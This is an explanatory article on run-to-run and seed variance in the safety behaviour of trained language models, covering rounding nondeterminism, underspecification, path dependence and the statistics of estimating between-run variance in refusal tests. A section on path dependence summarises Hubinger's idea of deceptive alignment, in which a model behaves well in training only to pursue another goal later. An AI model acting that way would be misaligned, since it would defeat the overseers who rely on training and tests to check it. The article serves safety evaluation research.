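# Random-seed and run-to-run variance in the safety behaviour of trained models

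## What a training run is and what changes when it is repeated

Run-to-run variance is how much models differ when a developer repeats the same training procedure. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two models trained the same way end up with different weights and behave differently on some inputs. This has long been a nuisance for people comparing small gains in accuracy. It matters more in safety testing, because a safety test measures one finished model, and developers often replace that model with a new one.

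Suppose a developer tests a chat assistant before release by sampling 20 answers to each of 500 harmful requests, and 200 of the 10,000 answers are harmful. (These numbers are invented.) A month later the developer repairs a faulty data file and trains the assistant again. The second assistant scores the same as the first on the usual tests of knowledge and coding. Is its rate of harmful answers still 2 percent?

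A *training run* is one complete execution of a training procedure. It ends with one set of *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds. The *recipe* is everything the developer fixes on purpose: data, architecture, objective and settings. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, because computers produce random numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. *Sibling runs* are runs of the same recipe that differ only in seed, hardware noise or a minor setting. Developers test a *checkpoint*, the weights saved at one point in a run.

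The 2 percent in the example is a *failure rate*, the share of answers that are harmful or otherwise unacceptable on a stated set of prompts. Many researchers instead report a *non-refusal rate*, the share of sampled answers to a harmful request in which the model does not refuse. If the assistant refuses one of the 500 requests in 17 of its 20 answers, its non-refusal rate on that request is 15 percent. The two measures can differ because a model may fail to refuse and still write nothing that would help anyone do harm.

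### The stages of training and the random choices in each

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of general text. After each batch of text, the software computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

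The seed sets the initial weights, which the software typically draws from a bell curve around zero. It also sets the order in which the model reads the training text, but doesn't change the corpus itself. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe the ordering in unusual detail because they built their small language model so that outsiders could check every training step. One random generator, which starts from the training seed, picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics. Others, which start from the same seed combined with the name of the source, shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software then joins the documents and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens.

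Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step so that the model does not come to depend on a few of them. The seed then also determines which units are switched off. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, turn dropout off, so the pretraining seed in their models controls only the initial weights and the data order.

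A freshly pretrained model, or base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful ones. Developers add those behaviours in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, including some where the right answer is a refusal. In the public post-training recipe that Chang and colleagues follow, the safety data comes in at this stage. Preference training then shows the model pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and preference training starts from the fine-tuned weights, so the seed determines much less than it does in pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' models, a post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

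The seed can affect more in reinforcement learning because it helps determine the training data. The model samples its own answers at random, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model gets a request for a phishing email early in this stage. If it samples a clear refusal in one run, which scores well, and a muddled half-answer in a repeat with a different seed, which scores badly, the two runs learn from different texts from that step on.

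Some models are then trained further by a customer. An online shop, for instance, might fine-tune the finished assistant on a few thousand of its own support conversations. This run has its own seed, which again sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the customer adds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model for classifying text, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across seeds, yet two runs with different seeds gave different answers to about one question in twenty. On one small inference task, the accuracy itself had a standard deviation of 18 points. Five seeds on a classifier are weak evidence about chat assistants, but they show that the order of examples can matter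 even when nearly all the starting weights are shared.

### Why the same seed can give different weights

The seed does not fully determine the result of training. When the developer reruns the old recipe with the old seed on ordinary hardware, differences in rounding often produce an assistant that differs from the first.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancy is far smaller, but every step of training a language model involves an enormous number of long sums.

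*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways the order of addition can change. Developers spread a model and its data over many graphics processors (GPUs), and the number of GPUs determines how the software splits each sum. Inside a GPU, some operations add partial results in whatever order they finish, so the result depends on timing. *DASH* (2026) traces this effect to attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and to the step that computes its gradients. Software libraries also choose among several programs for the same operation, partly based on measured speed, and each program may add in a different order.

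Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of two and kept everything else the same. Some of the model's next-token predictions already differed before training began, and the training losses then drifted apart. Repeating the run on the same two GPUs reproduced it bit for bit. The switch from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit number format as in the common 16-bit one. Developers use such narrow formats because they make training cheaper.

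A training run is also harder to repeat on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw different random sequences from the same seed, and that with conventional data-loading software, changing the number of parallel workers changes the order of the batches. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, do not promise identical results across releases or platforms (PyTorch, *Reproducibility*, 2026).

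Developers can suppress most of this variation if they accept slower training. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often confuse. *Determinism* means that the same machine in the same environment returns the same result each time, and *reproducibility* means that different hardware also returns that result. The slowdown from determinism has become fairly small. Rhyner and colleagues put it at 2 percent for one large training library, compared with a factor of 5 to 7 for OPEN-1B, which guarantees reproducibility across hardware. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its V4 model on a fully deterministic system.

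With deterministic software and unchanged machines, the developer in the example can rebuild the first assistant exactly. But the developer is retraining because a data file was faulty, and repairing that file changes the arithmetic from the first batch that contains a repaired document. Determinism does not keep the new weights close to the old ones.

### How training enlarges small differences

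Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that rounding differences in the last digit of a sum affected trained models about as much as completely new initial weights did. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when the only variation came from low-level GPU operations, which no seed controls. In every case the models were right about 90 percent of the time, and any two of them disagreed on between 10 and 11 percent of the test images.

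The researchers then looked for the smallest change that would produce as much variation. In each run they changed one weight by a single bit, the smallest step the number format allows. The spread in accuracy was 0.21 points and the disagreement between runs was 10.6 percent. In one pair of runs, the accuracy of the altered model differed from that of the original by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end both models were back at about 90 percent, but with different weights. A small language model behaved the same way. Runs of a linear model, which has no hidden layers, did not diverge, but the effect appeared as soon as the researchers added one hidden layer.

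This explains why different sources of randomness had such similar effects. Any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same instability, which accounts for nearly all of the final spread.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when during training this happens. They ran two copies of a network with deterministic software and identical seeds and confirmed that, left alone, the copies finish exactly equal. Then they nudged the weights of one copy once, at a chosen moment, and trained both to the end. To judge whether the two had settled on different solutions, they measured the *loss barrier*. If θ and θ′ are the two final sets of weights and L is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

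L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)].

The barrier is measured by blending the two models in varying proportions and checking how much worse the blend gets than the models it came from. If the barrier is zero, the copies lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means that a ridge separates them.

At the very start of training, changing a single weight by less than ordinary hardware noise was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through. By the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced any barrier. Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the two copies were the same network with its units in a different order. Rearranging the units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies compute different functions, although a better matching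 method might find an order that does lower them.

Summers and Dinneen's result seems to contradict this. They trained their models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before introducing randomness, and the final spread was nearly as large as when randomness was present from the start. But Kwok and colleagues apply one nudge and then keep everything equal, while Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end. Summers and Dinneen also measure spread in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues measure barriers. The single nudge is the cleaner test of how sensitive a network is at a given moment. A real run without deterministic software is closer to Summers and Dinneen's 2021 set-up, since its rounding noise never stops.

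Post-training starts from a pretrained network, and Kwok and colleagues found such networks far more stable than random ones, so two fine-tuning runs from one base model should usually end up closer together than two runs from scratch. Their results for language models weaken that expectation somewhat. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers on two of the tasks. Their results for a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school mathematics also showed that longer pretraining can reduce stability. These measurements show that sibling runs reach different weights and partly different functions, but none of them concerns refusals or harmful answers, so they do not show how much the siblings' failure rates differ.

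### Four kinds of repetition

Researchers use "seed variance" for several different things, and a reader has to find out which one a given number describes.

| What the developer repeats | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The test, with a new sampling seed | The weights | The answers that the model happens to give |
| Post-training, with a new seed | The base model and all the data | The order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled answers |
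| Pretraining, with a new seed | The recipe | The initial weights, the order of the text and every later stage |
| Training, with a small change of settings | Nearly all of the recipe | A learning rate, the number of GPUs, a repaired file |

Changing the sampling seed involves no new training. If the developer puts the 500 requests to the first assistant again, the new set of 10,000 answers might contain 190 harmful ones, or 212. This variation is measurement noise, and sampling more answers reduces it. Developers sometimes try to remove it by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Answers from commercial services still vary at that setting, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the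 group affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes this mechanism. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can swap them, which changes the rest of the answer.

Changing either the post-training seed or the pretraining seed produces new weights, but only changing the pretraining seed produces a new base model. If every model in a comparison shares a base model, researchers cannot tell how much of the models' behaviour comes from that one pretraining run. They still tend to repeat only post-training, because pretraining takes much more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. Reusing a pretraining seed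 does not reproduce the original base model unless the developer also controls hardware noise. Chang and colleagues also tried reruns with the same seed.

When developers repeat a run, they probably most often do so with a small change of settings, since few retrain just to get a new seed. The change leads to different weights, as a new seed would, and it may also shift the average failure rate over all the runs the developer could have made. If the second assistant gives harmful answers 3 percent of the time, the repaired file may have caused the rise, or another run of the old recipe might also have come out at 3 percent. The developer cannot tell which by comparing one model from before the repair with one from after it, however many answers they sample from each.

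## Why equal test scores leave other behaviour undetermined

Developers usually judge a training run by the model's score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. A training recipe can produce many models that reach the same held-out score but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a recipe *underspecified* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

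To state the definition exactly, let P be the distribution that the training examples come from, and let ℓ(f(X), Y) be the penalty when model f answers input X and the right answer is Y. The model's error on the training distribution is its average penalty:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Let F* be the set of models that the recipe could produce with error close to the lowest achievable. The recipe is underspecified if F* contains many models. This matters only if the models behave differently, which they may do on inputs that do not come from P. A held-out test estimates only R_P, so it cannot distinguish between models in F*. The seed, or some other arbitrary choice, determines which one the developer gets.

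Suppose every harmful request in an assistant's safety data contains a violent or criminal word, and no harmless request does. An assistant that refuses whenever a request contains such a word and one that refuses whenever an answer would help someone do harm will both score perfectly on held-out requests from that data. They would respond differently to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and to a request for a poison recipe in polite chemical vocabulary.

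### A toy case with colour and shape

Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives an even simpler example. An image classifier learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Colour and shape predict the label equally well in training, so the training data does not determine what the classifier does with the swapped objects.

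A model with two weights shows how the seed can determine behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. The model predicts a label y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents colour and x₂ represents shape. The label and both features are +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In training x₁ = x₂ = y, so the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)y, which equals y whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. If the colours are then swapped, x₁ = −x₂ and the prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)x₁. Its sign matches colour if w₁ is larger and shape if w₂ is larger.

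Training never changes which weight is larger. Because the two features are always equal, both weights receive the same gradient at every step, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. Runs that start at (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) both get perfect test scores, but the first ends at (0.6, 0.4) and classifies by colour, while the second ends at (0.4, 0.6) and classifies by shape.

Hubinger notes that, in practice, networks trained on this task always use colour. A small change to the toy model reproduces this. If colour takes the values +3 and −3, its weight receives three times the gradient, and every run whose starting weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3 ends up using colour. The training recipe then determines which rule the model learns, although the data still fits both. A developer who wanted the model to use shape would get the wrong model every time, and agreement between runs would not be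 evidence that the models had learned the intended rule.

D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification can arise even when the model has the right form. They simulated an epidemic with a standard set of equations in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determines only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

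The researchers distinguish such failures from *structural* ones, in which a model scores best on the training data by learning the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and any sibling would probably fail in the same way on unmarked skin. If siblings with equal scores differ widely on new inputs, structural failure cannot be the whole explanation.

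### The early experiments on repeated runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs shared BERT's pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On held-out examples, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

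The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses the shortcut would say it does. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

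Accuracy was fairly consistent across models in five of the six HANS categories, but in the sixth, which contains the swapped sentences, it ranged from 5% to 55%. In some cases the models consistently failed. When the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers"), none recognised more than 4% of the false inferences. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not always reveal differences between sibling models, which can make the same mistakes.

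D'Amour and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on larger image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model, from scratch with different seeds. They fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. They tested all the models on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, corrupted versions of the same photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

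| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelating the test images raised the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across runs more than twentyfold, while changing their brightness only about tripled it. The corrupted test sets contain the same photographs as the ordinary one, so a smaller test set cannot explain the increase. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have found the runs that handled corruption better by picking the highest ordinary accuracy.

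For language, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times per task. The 100 models for sentence inference scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out set, but their scores varied widely on HANS and on tests with misspellings or irrelevant phrases added. The pretraining seed still affected results after fine-tuning, as models from the same pretraining run tended to score alike. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a run that did well on one could do badly on another.

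Some of these differences had social consequences. The models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy. The researchers concluded that a stress-test result describes one checkpoint, and that a claim about an architecture or a training method needs several seeds.

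Their medical cases are weaker evidence. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and by more than the smaller sample would explain. Ten skin-condition models also differed more within some skin types than overall. Two types stood out, but the extra variation in one of them could be due to chance differences between small groups, and the researchers call the whole analysis exploratory.

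D'Amour and colleagues also mathematically analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer learns. For any one trained copy, they could construct a small shift of the inputs that tripled its error but barely affected another copy with different random weights. The two copies had the same error on ordinary inputs. An attacker who searches one model for weaknesses may therefore find some that another copy does not share. Likewise, if a developer searches one model and finds no weaknesses, another copy may still have some.

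### Groups of runs that follow different rules

Siblings that differ might lie anywhere along a range or fall into a few distinct groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. For each pair, they measured the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the line between the two sets of weights, using only ordinary validation examples and no HANS sentences.

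The models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each and higher ones between them. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. It averaged 9.6% on the HANS sentences where the shared-words shortcut fails, against 30.1% for the larger cluster. The models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure but more prone to wrongly assume that a sentence implies any clause inside it.

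The clusters explain only part of the variation. Within the larger one, accuracy on the same HANS sentences had a standard deviation of 11 points. The clusters also scored differently on the ordinary test (83.9% versus 84.4%), and this gap, though small, was large relative to the spread inside each cluster. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, they found better accuracy on HANS and no clear clusters.

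Later work found that a single run can also switch between rules during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models on sentences that could teach either a rule based on grammatical structure or one based on word order. Training loss and accuracy on sentences like those in the training data were steady and nearly identical across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two until training ended. A developer who saved the weights from one of these unstable runs a few thousand steps later might have had a model that behaved differently.

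Other recent results show much closer agreement. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on thousands of combinations of grammatical construction and training condition. Scores mostly agreed. Two constructions had gaps two to three times the average, and accuracy on them was only about 75%. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-word predictions across seeds throughout pretraining. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster and the smallest never did, and agreement was better on common words than on rare ones. Both results fit the idea that sibling models agree on behaviour they have learned thoroughly from the data, but they do not show that siblings agree on a request unlike anything in the training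 data.

### When unfamiliar inputs add little variation

The main contrary evidence comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which the test data differs from the training data in ways that occur in practice, such as images from a new hospital or from wildlife cameras in new locations. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% on the shifted data and 2.0% on data like the training set. These averages exclude two datasets where accuracy under shift is measured on a small subpopulation, because the small size itself makes accuracy more variable.

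*WILDS* tentatively suggests that its training method explains the result. Most of its training sets combine several sources, such as several hospitals. In the toy case, adding a second source where colour and shape disagree would rule out one of the two rules, and data from several hospitals may likewise rule out a shortcut that works in only one of them. *WILDS* also chose among models using separate validation data that was itself shifted, which could exclude some models that had learned a shortcut.

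The type of test probably matters as well. HANS was designed to separate models that use a shortcut from models that do not, whereas data from a new hospital may differ in many ways without testing the behaviour on which two sibling models differ. ObjectNet, which does not target one particular shortcut, gave an intermediate result in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation two to five times that on comparable ordinary images.

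Noise may also hide a difference. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT. Their accuracy on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the researchers estimated a standard deviation of only 0.21 points for accuracy over all the examples the test set could have contained. The rest of the variation arose because some runs happen to do better on the particular examples in any finite test set. If such noise inflated both *WILDS* averages, the true ratio between them is larger than 2.6 to 2.0.

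Similar spreads can also both be large. A standard deviation of 2.0% on familiar data is about twenty times what D'Amour and colleagues found on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *WILDS* is good evidence that a shift in the data need not make sibling models differ more, but a developer with these models would still see them differ by several points.

### The argument from path dependence

Hubinger is interested in underspecification because he worries about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves another goal it will pursue later. Such a model would look the same in training as a sincerely well-behaved one. Which of the two results then depends on the training process's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

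Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask how much the outcome depends on the details of training. If path dependence is high, small differences early on lead to models that behave differently, so one good run would be weak evidence about the others. It would be strong evidence if path dependence is low, because similar runs then arrive at essentially the same solution whatever they learned first. In 2022, Hubinger considered both possible and leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

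The pessimistic conclusion about siblings rests on four premises:

- Several solutions fit the training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere.
- What a run learns early determines which solution it reaches.
- Runs of the same recipe learn different things early.
- Later training does not replace what a run learned early.

The HANS and ImageNet experiments support the premise that several solutions exist, though *WILDS* suggests that the differences between them may be modest. There is also good evidence that early training matters. Kwok and colleagues found that a small disturbance early in training can leave two copies of a network with a loss barrier between them, and *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) cites five earlier studies in which later behaviour depended on the first passes through the data.

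A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post objected that runs often learn the same things in the same order. The reader pointed to *induction heads*, parts of a language model that look for earlier occurrences of the current word and use what followed them to predict what comes next. Induction heads appear suddenly, at around the same point in training, across a range of model sizes and architectures, though the reader added that the timing seemed very sensitive to how a model encodes word positions. Because induction heads improve prediction on almost any text, the training loss strongly favours them. Their regular appearance shows that runs converge on what the loss rewards, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour that the loss leaves open, such as how a model responds to an unusual harmful request. Another commenter made a similar distinction, expecting low path dependence for the loss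 and moderate to high path dependence for particular behaviours.

The evidence is mixed on whether later training replaces early learning. Juneja and colleagues followed the clusters during fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same tasks in opposite orders and then on identical data. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two models met a preset standard for matching behaviour, but they still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions and kept internal traces of the training order.

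Hubinger's main counterexample is *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic makes no visible progress towards a general rule for a very long time, then learns the exact algorithm. What the network learns early does not seem to affect the final result. This may not apply to refusals, because arithmetic has one exact answer, while the training data for refusals rarely determines a single rule. Grokking also took far more training than the task seemed to need.

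Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the route taken in training matters little. Models from separate training runs can still differ. If the random weights that fit the data are split evenly between two rules, training runs will be split evenly too, and one run will be a poor guide to the next even though the route had no effect.

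Almost every seed could also lead to the same solution while a minor change to the training recipe leads to a different one. One commenter described a small network that reached a different solution when its first 100 or so steps included a penalty on large weights, and kept that solution for at least 5,000 further steps without the penalty. A developer who has compared several seeds and found them alike therefore doesn't yet know what a changed setting or a repaired data file would do.

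Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency between runs from consistency over time, meaning how well a model halfway through training predicts the finished one. They leave open whether more of one means less of the other. If runs differ from one another but each is stable over time, a safety test midway through the new run would tell a developer more than a thorough test of the old one. The wavering runs in *Sometimes I am a Tree* had neither kind of consistency, so only a test of the final weights would have been informative.

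Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on a fixed dataset. Another commenter on the post expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from reinforcement learning. There, unlike in training on fixed text, the model learns from its own sampled answers, so an early accident can reinforce itself.

The mechanism is plausible, but the commenter offered no experiment. Hubinger points out that identical reinforcement learning set-ups often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Those failures are visible in the training score, so they do not show that runs with equal scores differ in ways the score doesn't measure. To test this, researchers have to repeat reinforcement learning on one base model, keep the runs with similar scores, and compare their behaviour on requests that the grader never scored.

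## Separating differences between runs from measurement noise

Two siblings would probably get different scores on a safety test even if their weights were identical. Each score depends on which answers the model happened to give, which prompts the developer chose and how a judge labelled the answers. (The judge is usually another language model.) To find out how much the siblings themselves differ, the developer has to estimate this noise and subtract it. The work goes in this order:

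1. Fix the prompts, the sampling temperature and the judge, and use them unchanged for every run.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt and keep the label of every answer as well as the total.
3. Test one checkpoint twice, with the same weights but new sampling seeds.
4. Test the siblings, and compare the spread of their scores with the noise.

The third step is to check the noise estimate, before relying on it, by testing the same checkpoint twice. If a checkpoint fails on 5 percent of 1,000 independent answers, the rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so two tests should typically differ by about 1 point and rarely by more than 2. A larger gap means something besides sampling is changing, such as the judge or the serving software. Fraser and colleagues (2025) also tested one model repeatedly in their study of fine-tuning on harmless data.

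### Noise from sampled answers

A model with fixed weights may refuse a request in one answer and comply in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts drew answers with different labels.

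These are sampling seeds. Larsen trained no models, so the study measures noise on four fixed sets of weights but not the effect of retraining.

The range of 18 to 28 percent also depends on the study's design. It pools results from four temperatures. With five answers at a temperature of 1, between 13 and 24 percent of prompts flipped. At a temperature of 0, between 5 and 12 percent still did, probably because of rounding on the GPUs. Some flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 25 to 11 percent.

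Flip rates also rise with the number of answers. If a model complies with a request 5 percent of the time, the chance of seeing a flip is 23 percent with five answers and 64 percent with 20. A flip rate therefore can't serve as the noise term for a model's overall score.

The overall score can be fairly stable even when the answers to many prompts switch between refusal and compliance. Suppose a model complies at random half the time on a quarter of Larsen's prompts and always refuses the rest. With one answer per prompt, its compliance rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.84 percentage points, because most of the switches cancel out. Verdicts on single prompts are less reliable. In Larsen's data, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.4 percent of the time.

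There are two ways to estimate sampling noise. The developer can repeat the whole test several times and compute the variance of the total scores, or compute the variance of the answers to each prompt and combine the results. For N prompts with K answers each, where pᵢ is the failure rate on prompt i, the second method gives

sampling variance = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated both methods with 100 questions and five repeats. The estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions, because it used only five totals, while the question-level estimate averaged over 100 questions.

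Wang points out that this shortcut works only if the randomness acts separately on each question. Sampling seeds meet that condition, but training seeds don't, because a run that learned to refuse less firmly may fail on many prompts together. Its errors then don't cancel as sampling errors do. The developer can measure sampling noise precisely on one checkpoint, but needs several training runs to measure the variance between them.

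### Noise from the choice of prompts

A different but equally suitable set of harmful requests would have given a different score. Wang separates this *data noise* from the *prediction noise* of sampling. If A is the score of one answer and x is the prompt, then

Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)].

The first term is the variance of the true rates across prompts, and collecting more answers to the same prompts does not reduce its effect. The second is the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

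Researchers usually estimate data noise with the bootstrap, in which they draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the score many times. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, combined it with five sampled answers per question on a multilingual question-answering test. For the model Aya Expanse 8B, the standard deviation averaged 1.24 points across resampled questions and 0.76 across repeated answers. They call the second figure "seed-to-seed" variation. In their general formula, the term also covers variation from retraining, but in this experiment they only sampled new answers.

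Prompts often come in related groups, which makes the simple bootstrap underestimate uncertainty. A jailbreak test may wrap one harmful request in dozens of templates, and a model that helps with the request in one template is more likely to help in another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that accounts for these groups and found that it was up to 3 times the naive one on real tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated groups of related questions and found ratios of 1.4 to 2.1. The developer can account for groups in the bootstrap by resampling whole requests, with all their templates, instead of single prompts.

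### From five scores to a between-run variance

Let θᵣ be the true failure rate of run r on the fixed prompts, which is the rate the developer would find with unlimited answers. The measured score is θᵣ plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the variances add:

observed variance of run scores = between-run variance + noise variance.

Suppose a developer trains the same model five times, samples 1,000 answers from each run, and measures failure rates of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. The mean is 5 percent. The deviations from the mean are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives an observed variance of 5 squared percentage points.

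If the answers are independent, a run with a failure rate of p percent has a noise variance of p(100 − p)/1,000 squared points. This is 0.20 for the best run and 0.74 for the worst, with an average of about 0.47. Subtracting that average from the observed variance of about 5.0 leaves a between-run variance of about 4.5, which is a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Noise explains less than a tenth of the observed variance, so sampling more answers from these five models would hardly change the result.

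If the same five scores came from only 100 answers per run, the noise variance would be 4.7 squared points, leaving 0.3 for real differences between runs. Five tests of a single model would produce at least this much spread more than a third of the time.

Five runs still give only a rough estimate of the between-run standard deviation. If the true rates follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval in the first case is about 1.2 to 6.4 points. The subtraction can also give a negative number when the scores happen to be close together. Researchers then usually report zero, but there may still be real differences too small for the test to detect. When most runs show no failures, this arithmetic no longer works and the developer needs a statistical model designed for rare events.

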